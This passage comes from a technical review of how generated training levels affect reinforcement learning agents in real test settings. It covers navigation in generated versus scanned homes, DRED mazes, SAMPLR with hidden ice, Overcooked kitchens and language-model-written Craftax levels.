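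| Training homes | Generated houses | HSSD houses | HM3D scans | MP3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 generated, with floor areas like HSSD's | – | – | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 generated | 80.7% | 31.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 122 from HSSD | 9.6% | 54.8% | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| 145 HM3D scans | – | – | 48.1% | 30.8% |

Agents trained on 122 human-made houses did better on both sets of scans than agents trained on 10,000 generated ones. (One passage of the paper gives 12.6% instead of 14.4% for the HSSD agents on MP3D.) Increasing the number of generated houses from 122 to 10,000 added only three percentage points on each set of scans. That comparison is a little unfair to the larger set, because Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 generated houses to match HSSD in floor area and so favoured large ones.

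In the second row, students trained on 10,000 generated houses succeed in 81% of attempts in generated houses they have never seen, so they have not merely memorised their training houses. In the HM3D scans they succeed in 12.5%. This comparison is missing for the Formula One circuits.

The last row helps to separate difficulty from overfitting. Agents of the same design that trained on scans succeed in 48% of attempts in unseen HM3D homes. If 48% is about the best this kind of agent can do there, harder homes account for 33 of the 68 points, and training in the wrong kind of home accounts for the other 35 or 36. The true share for difficulty is probably smaller, because an agent trained on thousands of scans instead of 145 might do better than 48%.

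Agents trained on HSSD also do badly in houses unlike those they trained in. They succeed in 55% of attempts in new HSSD houses but in under 10% in generated ones, although the generated houses should be easier to search because they have, on average, about a quarter of the walkable floor area. HSSD houses evidently have their own peculiarities, but these are closer to those of real homes, which gives the agents their advantage on the scans.

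Further training on the 145 scanned HM3D homes removed the differences between the agents. Those that had started on HSSD then succeeded in 48.2% of attempts, those that had started on 10,000 generated houses in 48.3%, and those that had started on just 60 generated houses in 47.9%. Agents trained only on the scans reached 48.1%, so the earlier training made no difference to the final success rate.

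### Layout or appearance

The comparison of 122 generated houses with 122 HSSD houses uses the same simulator and agent, and roughly the same floor area. Agents trained on the HSSD houses score ten points higher on HM3D, but those houses differ from the generated ones in both layout and appearance, so we can't attribute the difference in scores to layout alone.

Khanna and colleagues found that HSSD houses contain about 330 objects on average, nearly the same as the HM3D homes, while ProcTHOR houses contain about 75. They also compared pictures of the houses on a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, where 0 means no difference. ProcTHOR's pictures scored 88.5 against HM3D's and HSSD's scored 65.2, while two different sets of real scans score about 18 against each other. For 28 kinds of object, they counted how often each pair stood within a metre of each other. The rank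 correlation of these counts with HM3D's was 0.22 for HSSD and 0.08 for ProcTHOR, so neither set has its objects arranged much like the scanned homes.

The change of simulator is probably not the main cause of the drop. Deitke and colleagues trained their agent in AI2-THOR and tested it in Habitat, where it succeeded in 9.7% of attempts on HM3D. Khanna and colleagues both trained and tested in Habitat and got 12.5%. The agents Khanna and colleagues used also had a compass and a position sensor, and the two studies did not use all the same test homes, so the effect of the simulator alone may be even smaller than this 2.8-point difference. In either simulator, however, only the scanned homes have surfaces taken from photographs.

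HSSD houses would allow a cleaner test because their objects are separate. A researcher could replace every object with a ProcTHOR object of the same kind and similar size, and give the walls and floors ProcTHOR's materials. If students trained in generated houses then did much better, unfamiliar objects and textures had been holding them back. If they did as badly as before, the layout was the cause. Scans don't permit this swap because their furniture and walls form one continuous surface. *LIVIN* (2026) describes detailed replicas of individual lived-in homes, with everyday belongings and doors and drawers that move. The objects in these replicas are modeled separately, so the same swap may be possible in copies of real homes.

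The errors that remain after training on scans suggest what else is hard. Khanna and colleagues sorted 100 failures of an agent trained on HSSD and then on HM3D. In 33 cases the agent left part of the home unexplored, often because it kept circling through the same rooms, and in 14 the object was on another floor. In 38 it failed to recognise the object or stopped at the wrong one. Since the agent failed in just over half of its attempts, failures with the object on another floor made up about 7% of all attempts. An agent trained in single-storey houses can hardly do better on those, but they explain only a small part of its shortfall.

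### Navigation without textures

Some navigation systems avoid most of the appearance problem by working from a map. A separate program recognises objects in the camera image and marks them on a floor plan. The learned navigation policy receives only the marks, so a generated sofa and a real one produce nearly the same input.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *NaviScale*, trained a network to guess from a partial map of a home where the unseen objects are. They used supervised learning, in which the network compares its guess with the complete map, instead of reinforcement learning. The rest of the system then steers the agent to the predicted spot. With the same network and different training maps, the system achieved these results in 20 unseen HM3D homes:

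| Source of the training maps | Success |
|---|---|
| ProcTHOR houses | 55.2% |
| MP3D scans | 58.6% |
| HM3D scans | 59.6% |
| Both sets of scans | 61.9% |
| Real floor plans filled with scanned rooms | 64.3% |

The gap between training on ProcTHOR and training on HM3D is 4.4 percentage points here, compared with about 36 in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, where the agents worked from camera pictures. This suggests that unfamiliar appearance caused most of the larger gap. But the two systems are very different, and the map-based agent is still fairly capable with a poorly trained network, because its programs for recognising objects and planning paths don't depend on the training maps.

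This network's success still depends on layout. When Lan and colleagues filled the rooms of real floor plans at random, so that a bedroom could receive the contents of a kitchen, success fell from 64.3% to 44.2%. ProcTHOR's maps are much better than these randomly filled plans. Its rules evidently put objects in suitable rooms, but its maps lack something that the scanned homes contain.

ProcTHOR's houses may fall short in their floor plans. Lan and colleagues based their generator on real homes by taking floor plans from property listings. For a fixed number of training maps, using more floor plans generally helped more than refurnishing the same ones. They suggest that this is because an agent can quickly look around the room it is in but has to walk a long way if it guesses wrong about another room. ProcTHOR has many floor plans, but they all come from the same 16 specifications and the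 same way of dividing up a rectangle. Lan and colleagues did not combine ProcTHOR's floor plans with scanned rooms, which would show whether the plans or the furnishings caused the 9-point loss.

### Same furniture, different arrangement

Comparisons that change only the layout are rare. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a study of navigation on two-dimensional maps, notes that researchers had used many layout generators without systematically studying how the choice of generator affects what an agent can do elsewhere. An experiment by Liu, Qin and Wan in *SceneBloom* (2026) comes close to such a comparison for furniture. Their generator plans the areas of a room with a language model that can also process images, uses an image generator to draw the furniture in each area, and turns the drawings into 3D rooms. As a control, they kept the same rooms and objects but placed the furniture in random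 positions, facing random directions.

Researchers trained a map-based agent by reinforcement learning on 40, 80 or 120 houses from each source. Training changes only the policy that chooses where to search next. The table gives the agent's success in 36 real homes from HM3D, averaged over three training runs.

| Training homes | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
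| Generated rooms, furniture placed at random | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Generated rooms, positions chosen by a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Generated rooms, furniture arranged from drawings | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

An untrained policy succeeds in 29.7% of attempts. Training with randomly placed furniture adds about 3 percentage points on average, and arranging the furniture sensibly adds another 2.4. This second gain is the most direct evidence that the arrangement of generated furniture affects success in real homes, since the objects, textures and rooms are the same in both cases.

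However, randomly placed furniture often splits the floor into separate parts. In the 80-house sets, the largest connected part covers 98% of the walkable floor in the arranged houses and 87% in the random ones. The students may therefore have done worse because they could search only part of a house in training, not because the furniture stood in odd places. A fairer control would discard random arrangements that split the floor.

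In this experiment, the generated houses were also better training material than the same number of real scans. Liu and colleagues report that the agent chose to stop in 92% of training attempts in the generated houses and 75% in the scans. The other attempts ran out of time, so the student had fewer complete searches to learn from in the scans. A home that closely resembles the test homes may still be too hard to learn from early in training.

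A second experiment changed how often the generator hid the object from the agent. Liu and colleagues took an agent that had already trained on real scans and continued its training in single generated rooms. In these rooms, the object stayed hidden after the agent made a full turn on the spot in only 0.8% of training attempts, compared with 59% of attempts in the real test homes. They then added tall wardrobes that blocked the view, which raised the training figure to 16%.

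Success in the real homes rose from 48.6% without the wardrobes to 49.5% with them. That is a gain of only 0.9 points, or about eight of the 864 test attempts, though it was 1.5 points when Liu and colleagues left out attempts with wrongly labelled objects. With the wardrobes in place but the other furniture scattered at random, success was 48.3%, about the same as before the extra training. Even with the wardrobes, an object was far more likely to be in view during training than in the real homes.

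## Building the generator around the levels that matter

Liu and colleagues manually corrected one property of their generator by adding wardrobes to the generated rooms. Other researchers build the whole generator around examples of the levels the student will eventually face.

### Learning a generator from 512 levels

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *DRED*, using mazes of 15×15 cells. The student sees only the cells around it and isn't told where the goal is. Garcin and colleagues want it to do well in mazes where moss is more common near the goal and lava, which ends the attempt, is more common far from it. A good student in these mazes heads for the moss. They are only a small part of what the simulator can build, which also includes mazes with moss in random places or far from the goal, where heading for moss would be useless or harmful.

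The student is supposed to exploit the moss rule, because the levels that matter share it.

Training starts from 512 mazes that follow the rule. Data-regularised environment design (DRED) uses them to make more:

1. Before the student starts training, DRED fits a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) to the 512 mazes. One network, the encoder, turns a maze $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over short lists of numbers, or codes. A second network, the decoder, turns a code $z$ back into a maze. Fitting maximises

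$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes of all mazes close to a common distribution $p(z)$, so that points between two known codes also tend to decode to sensible mazes.

2. During training, DRED picks pairs of starting mazes, moves step by step from one code to the other, and decodes the points in between.
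3. The student plays each new maze without learning from it. The maze goes into a store if the student solves it at least once and its prediction-error score, the one PLR uses, beats that of the worst generated maze there.
4. The student trains on mazes from the store. Early on, these are almost all starting mazes, and the generated ones enter gradually.

Over 70% of the mazes that come from points between two codes are solvable, although the VAE's training doesn't explicitly reward this.

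Garcin and colleagues use two measures of how far training has moved away from the starting mazes. The *ShiftGap* compares returns:

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi)=\sum_{i\in\Lambda}P_\Lambda(i)\,V_i(\pi)-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}V_i(\pi)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the store, $P_\Lambda(i)$ is the probability of training on maze $i$, $V_i(\pi)$ is the student's return on that maze, and $L$ is the set of starting mazes. A large ShiftGap means the student does well on the mazes it trains on and badly on the starting mazes.

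The other measure compares the mazes themselves. Garcin and colleagues record how often each type of tile appears at each walking distance from the goal. If $p$ is this distribution for the training mazes, $q$ the one for the starting mazes, and $m$ their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

$$\text{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It is zero if the moss and lava lie at the same distances in both sets, and grows as they differ.

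The ordinary generalisation gap can miss such a shift. Students trained with ACCEL, which makes random edits to stored levels, earn 0.27 on average on the starting mazes and 0.29 on new mazes of the same kind, so they show no gap. Their ShiftGap is 0.66, so they must earn about 0.93 on the mazes they practise, where the moss rule doesn't hold.

| Training | Starting mazes | 2,048 held-out mazes | 448 edge cases | 216 large mazes | ShiftGap | JSD |
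|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED with VAE | 100% | 95% | 87% | 46% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DRED with random edits | 98% | 89% | 80% | 34% | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| PLR, starting mazes only | 100% | 79% | 45% | 10% | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Starting mazes, equally often | 99% | 77% | 40% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| ACCEL from the starting mazes | 66% | 57% | 41% | 13% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| DR | 48% | 49% | 46% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
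| ACCEL | 34% | 36% | 31% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| PLR⊥ | 28% | 29% | 19% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The percentages are solve rates. The edge cases have between a fifth and a half of the usual moss, and half of them also have two to five times the usual lava. The large mazes measure 45×45 cells.

Garcin and colleagues report that DRED with the VAE scores over three times as high as DR on the edge cases. That ratio is based on interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The ordinary mean return is twice as high for DRED (0.74) as for DR (0.37), and the solve rate is also roughly twice as high. DR's solve rate varies widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

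Students that train only on the 512 starting mazes memorise some of them, and their solve rate drops by more than 20 points on held-out mazes. The drop is 5 points with the VAE.

A program built all of these mazes, using the same four small patterns for the starting and held-out mazes and 14 others for the edge cases. The VAE copies whatever the starting mazes have in common, whether or not the designers intended it. If the goal had been on the right in all 512 starting mazes, the decoder would probably have kept it there, and the held-out mazes would have had it there too.

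Collecting enough target levels can also take a long time. Drawing 512 levels would take about 41 hours at the pace Bamford and colleagues drew their 100 EscapeRoom levels.

### Why ACCEL drifts away from its starting levels

Filling ACCEL's store with the 512 mazes before training raised its solve rate on held-out mazes from 36% to 57%, still well below the 79% solve rate of students trained only on those 512 mazes. The editor changes up to three random tiles at a time and can turn moss into lava or an empty cell. After 50 rounds of three changes each, it would have picked about half of a maze's 225 cells at least once. ACCEL chooses which edited mazes to keep using a score that doesn't depend on whether they follow the moss rule. Mazes that break the rule may even be more likely to be kept, because a student that follows moss will predict its return badly in them.

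DRED with random edits uses the same editor but solves 89% of held-out mazes. According to Garcin and colleagues, the two methods differ only in how they mix the mazes. DRED starts almost entirely with the original mazes and phases in the edited ones, while ACCEL samples the whole store by score from the beginning. Garcin and colleagues found that mazes that break the moss rule are particularly harmful early in training. The VAE adds 6 points on held-out mazes and 12 on large ones, so making new mazes that resemble the original ones also helps.

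The divergence doesn't fully predict these results. PLR on the starting mazes and ACCEL started from them both have a divergence of 0.29, but PLR's students do much better on held-out mazes. PLR replays some mazes more often than others, which changes the average distances of moss and lava, but every maze it replays still follows the rule.

### Hidden conditions and the wrong odds

DRED's students can see moss, but in other tasks a feature that affects the best action may be hidden. A driver can't see black ice, for example, so a sensible speed depends on how common ice is. If a teacher picks icy roads more or less often than they occur in reality, the student misjudges how likely ice is. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*.

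Let $\tau$ be everything the student has observed and done so far, $\theta$ the hidden condition, and $\bar P$ the true distribution of levels. The student should act on the probabilities

$$\bar P(\theta\,|\,\tau)\propto \bar P(\theta)\,P(\tau\,|\,\theta)$$

A teacher that changes how often each $\theta$ occurs replaces $\bar P(\theta)$ with its own frequencies. This is harmless if $\tau$ already determines $\theta$, as when the student can see the whole maze. Otherwise, it can change which action looks best to the student.

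In one of their experiments, the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without being able to tell which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana 10. If the apple is correct in 70% of real levels, always eating the banana earns 3.0 points on average and always eating the apple earns 2.1. If a teacher raises the apple's share to 80% in training, the banana earns 2.0 and the apple 2.4, so the student learns to eat the apple and scores lower in the real levels.

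With PLR⊥, the share of levels where the apple was the correct fruit fluctuated during training, and the students did worst. DR kept the share at 70%, but its students struggled to get through the rooms and plateaued at about 1.0 point. The solution, which Jiang and colleagues call *naive grounding*, was to let PLR⊥ choose the rooms and to draw the correct fruit from the true distribution.

With ice, naive grounding has a cost, because the teacher can no longer choose icy tracks for extra practice. Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) allows that practice but corrects what the student learns from it:

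1. PLR⊥ replays a track, which may have far more ice than usual, and the student starts driving on it.
2. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the hidden ice using the true distribution and what the student has met so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the student's action, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.
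4. The first simulator carries out the same action on the original track and supplies the student's next picture.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in CarRacing with invisible ice that makes braking and accelerating impossible. Each short polygon of road is icy with probability $q$, and $q$ varies between tracks according to a Beta(1, 15) distribution, whose average is 1/16, or about 6%. If the car has crossed $n$ polygons and $k$ of them were icy, the expected share of ice is

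$$\frac{1+k}{16+n}$$

Suppose the teacher picks a track with $q=0.6$. At the start, the second simulator still puts ice on only about 6% of the road. After ten polygons, six of them icy, it puts ice on 27%. So the student can learn to drive at normal speed until it hits ice, and carefully afterwards.

The road shapes come from the Bézier generator of the 2021 experiments, and the tests again use the Formula One circuits. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs.

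| Ice on the test circuits | DR | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR does not reduce performance under ordinary conditions, and it helps most on very icy circuits. In the training distribution, about one track in 2,100 is more than 40% ice, and about one in 930,000 is more than 60% ice. SAMPLR's lead at 40% and 60% ice is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

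PLR⊥ exposed its students to less ice than DR did, even though it looks for difficult tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret is higher on dry tracks because a driver can get more reward there and so has more to lose. The resulting students were presumably overconfident, and they scored lowest at every level of ice.

The students in the DR column average 581 on slightly icy circuits, while the DR students in the original 2021 race-track results averaged 341 on dry ones. Ice makes driving harder, so if the rewards and time limits are the same, differences in training or in the network must account for at least 240 points. The 2021 score therefore understates how well a student can drive real circuits after practising on random Bézier tracks.

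Jiang and colleagues assume that the training distribution and the true distribution cover the same levels, so SAMPLR corrects only the probabilities of conditions that training already includes. The method also requires access to the true distribution and a simulator that can jump to any state.

### Generated kitchens with the walls of human-designed ones

In the cooperative game Overcooked, two players cook onions in a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Most studies use the same five human-designed kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, built a generator from them:

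1. It picks one of the five kitchens at random and removes everything except the walls and floor.
2. It puts a pot, a pile of onions, a pile of plates and a delivery point on walls that the players can reach.
3. It adds a second set of these objects on other walls and places the players.
4. Half the time, it turns the kitchen by 90 degrees.

This gives up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained students for 3 billion steps, each partnered with a copy of itself and given a new kitchen in each attempt. They compared these students with others that trained for as long in only one of the human-designed kitchens. Of that second group, some trained with a copy of themselves, some with a varied population of partners, and some with a partner that acted partly at random (a method called E3T).

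When Jha and colleagues paired students with unfamiliar partners, the students trained in generated kitchens did best on average across the five human-designed kitchens, even though the others had trained in the same kitchen they were tested in. In 100 new generated kitchens, the students trained with a population or with E3T earned no reward.

Eighty people then played with the students in two of the human-designed kitchens. Students from the generated kitchens scored higher with people than those trained with a population (p < 0.001), but lower than those trained with E3T. Participants rated the students from the generated kitchens as better partners than either of the other groups, and these students bumped into people least often.

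Jha and colleagues describe the five human-designed kitchens as held out, but the generator rejects a kitchen only if its pots, onions, plates and delivery points are all in the same places as in a test kitchen. A kitchen that differs only by one pile of onions moved one cell is allowed. The student also sees the walls of every test kitchen during training, because each of the five wall plans appears in a fifth of the training kitchens, in its original orientation half the time. If all attempts are equally long, the student trains for about 300 million steps within the exact walls of each test kitchen.

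In a small kitchen, the student may even see close copies of the test arrangement. If ten wall cells can hold objects, two of each of the four kinds of object can be placed in 113,400 ways. In 300 million steps, a student could play 1.5 million rounds of 200 steps, or about 13 rounds per arrangement on average.

Only the exact positions of the objects in the human-designed kitchens are therefore held out from training. The results show that students can handle new object positions and new partners in rooms with familiar walls, but not whether they have learned habits that work only in those rooms, such as a particular way round the central counter. The 100 generated test kitchens don't test for such habits either, since they have the same five wall plans. This doesn't make the comparison unfair to the other students, because they trained in the test kitchens themselves.

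A cleaner test would train each student on kitchens with four of the five wall plans, then have it play in the original kitchen with the fifth. Training a student for 3 billion steps takes about five hours at the reported speed of 10 million steps per minute, so training five students, one for each omitted plan, would take about 25 hours on one graphics processor. If these students did much worse than students trained on all five plans, the original results would have depended on familiar walls.

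Jha and colleagues trained copies of their student for another 100 million steps, each in a single human-designed test kitchen, which is equivalent to using the narrowest possible generator. The copies' scores with unfamiliar partners rose in the kitchens where they had trained further but fell in the 100 generated kitchens.

### Levels that a language model writes as code

Instead of narrowing the generator to the target levels, one can widen it until it covers them. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, have a language model write levels as Python programs. The target is Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. The method, DiCode, repeats four steps:

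1. It picks a stored level that the student solves at least half the time, provided that the student solves any levels already derived from it less than a quarter of the time.
2. The language model receives a description of this level and the student's success rates there and in the ordinary game. It writes a description of a new level.
3. The model turns the description into a program, which can set the map, the student's equipment, some of the rules, such as how much damage an enemy does, and the goal.
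4. DiCode runs the program briefly and discards it if it fails.

The student spends 20% of its training in ordinary Craftax and the rest in new and stored levels. It gets a large bonus for reaching a level's goal, because otherwise it tends to ignore the goal and collect the easy rewards of the ordinary game.

After 2 billion steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the students in 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode's students averaged 48.55 points, 17% more than the best alternative's 41.59, which came from training only in ordinary worlds. They made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with at most 15% for the other methods, and reached the second floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of attempts, which the other students almost never did. DiCode's early levels provided tools and nearby resources for making armour, and later ones removed these or sent the student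 straight to the second floor.

Both the changes to the world and the reports on the student's progress matter. When the language model could choose only the goal, the average fell to 42.82. When it had full control but no information about the student or earlier levels, the average was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. Using a smaller language model also lowered the average, to 44.38.

The experiment shows that levels written as code can give agents practice in situations that Craftax's ordinary generator rarely leads to. The 1,024 test worlds come from that generator, which also supplied a fifth of the training, so the experiment does not test transfer to human-designed levels.

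Such a generator has regularities of its own. The game engine is fixed, so no program can introduce an entirely new mechanic. Training also begins with levels that the researchers designed, and the language model is given example programs when it writes new ones, so later levels may inherit features from both. The model may also repeat certain patterns, such as putting iron close to the starting point in nearly every level that needs it. Mitsides and colleagues don't measure such patterns.

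A reader can work out many of the race tracks' regularities from the rules for twelve control points. Nobody can do that with a language model, so researchers would have to look for regularities in samples, for instance by measuring the distance from the start to the nearest iron in a few thousand levels. They could also test students on levels written by a different language model, although two models trained on similar text may produce levels with the same regularities.

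### The cost of using target levels in training

*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, by Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), widens the generator but reserves its human-designed levels for testing. Its method, ATLAS, generates both a maze and an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a maze without doors. DR students, which trained on random pairs, therefore learned little, while students trained with PLR⊥ or ACCEL did much better on 150 hand-designed problems. Because the generator doesn't build on those problems, a poor score on one can still reveal a weakness in the generator.

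A target level loses some of that value if researchers fit a generator to it. The same happens if they use it to choose settings, as with three of the Formula One circuits, or study it before writing the generator, as Justesen and colleagues did with their arcade games. Setting levels aside for testing avoids this but leaves fewer to learn from. Suppose researchers have 100 human-made levels and a student that solves half of such levels. If they test it on all 100, the standard error of its solve rate is 5 percentage points. If they put 90 into the generator and test it on the other ten, the standard error rises to 16 points, so they could detect only a very large drop.

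Researchers can reduce this problem by rotating which levels they hold out for testing. They could divide the twenty Formula One circuits into five groups of four, fit a generator to sixteen circuits, test agents trained on its levels on the other four, and repeat this until every circuit has been used for testing. This takes five times as much training. Levels with a common origin have to stay in the same group, so in Overcooked, all kitchens with the same walls would go together.

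A comparison with a generator that makes no use of the target levels can show how much of the benefit carries over. Let $T$ be the solve rate of students from the fitted generator and $G$ that of students from the ordinary one. The part of the gain that is specific to the levels used for fitting is

$$(T_{\text{used}}-G_{\text{used}})-(T_{\text{unused}}-G_{\text{unused}})$$

Subtracting $G$ corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of levels. In the experiment by Garcin and colleagues, DRED with the VAE beats DR by 52 percentage points on the starting mazes and by 46 on the held-out ones, so only 6 points of its lead are specific to the starting mazes. PLR trained only on the starting mazes beats DR by 52 and 30 points, so 22 points of its lead are specific to them.

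This calculation can't detect a regularity that the used and unused levels share. Whether that matters depends on what the target levels represent. A student that only has to drive Formula One circuits can safely rely on anything they all have in common. But if the circuits are a sample of roads in general, researchers also need test levels from another source, such as country roads, few of which form a closed loop.
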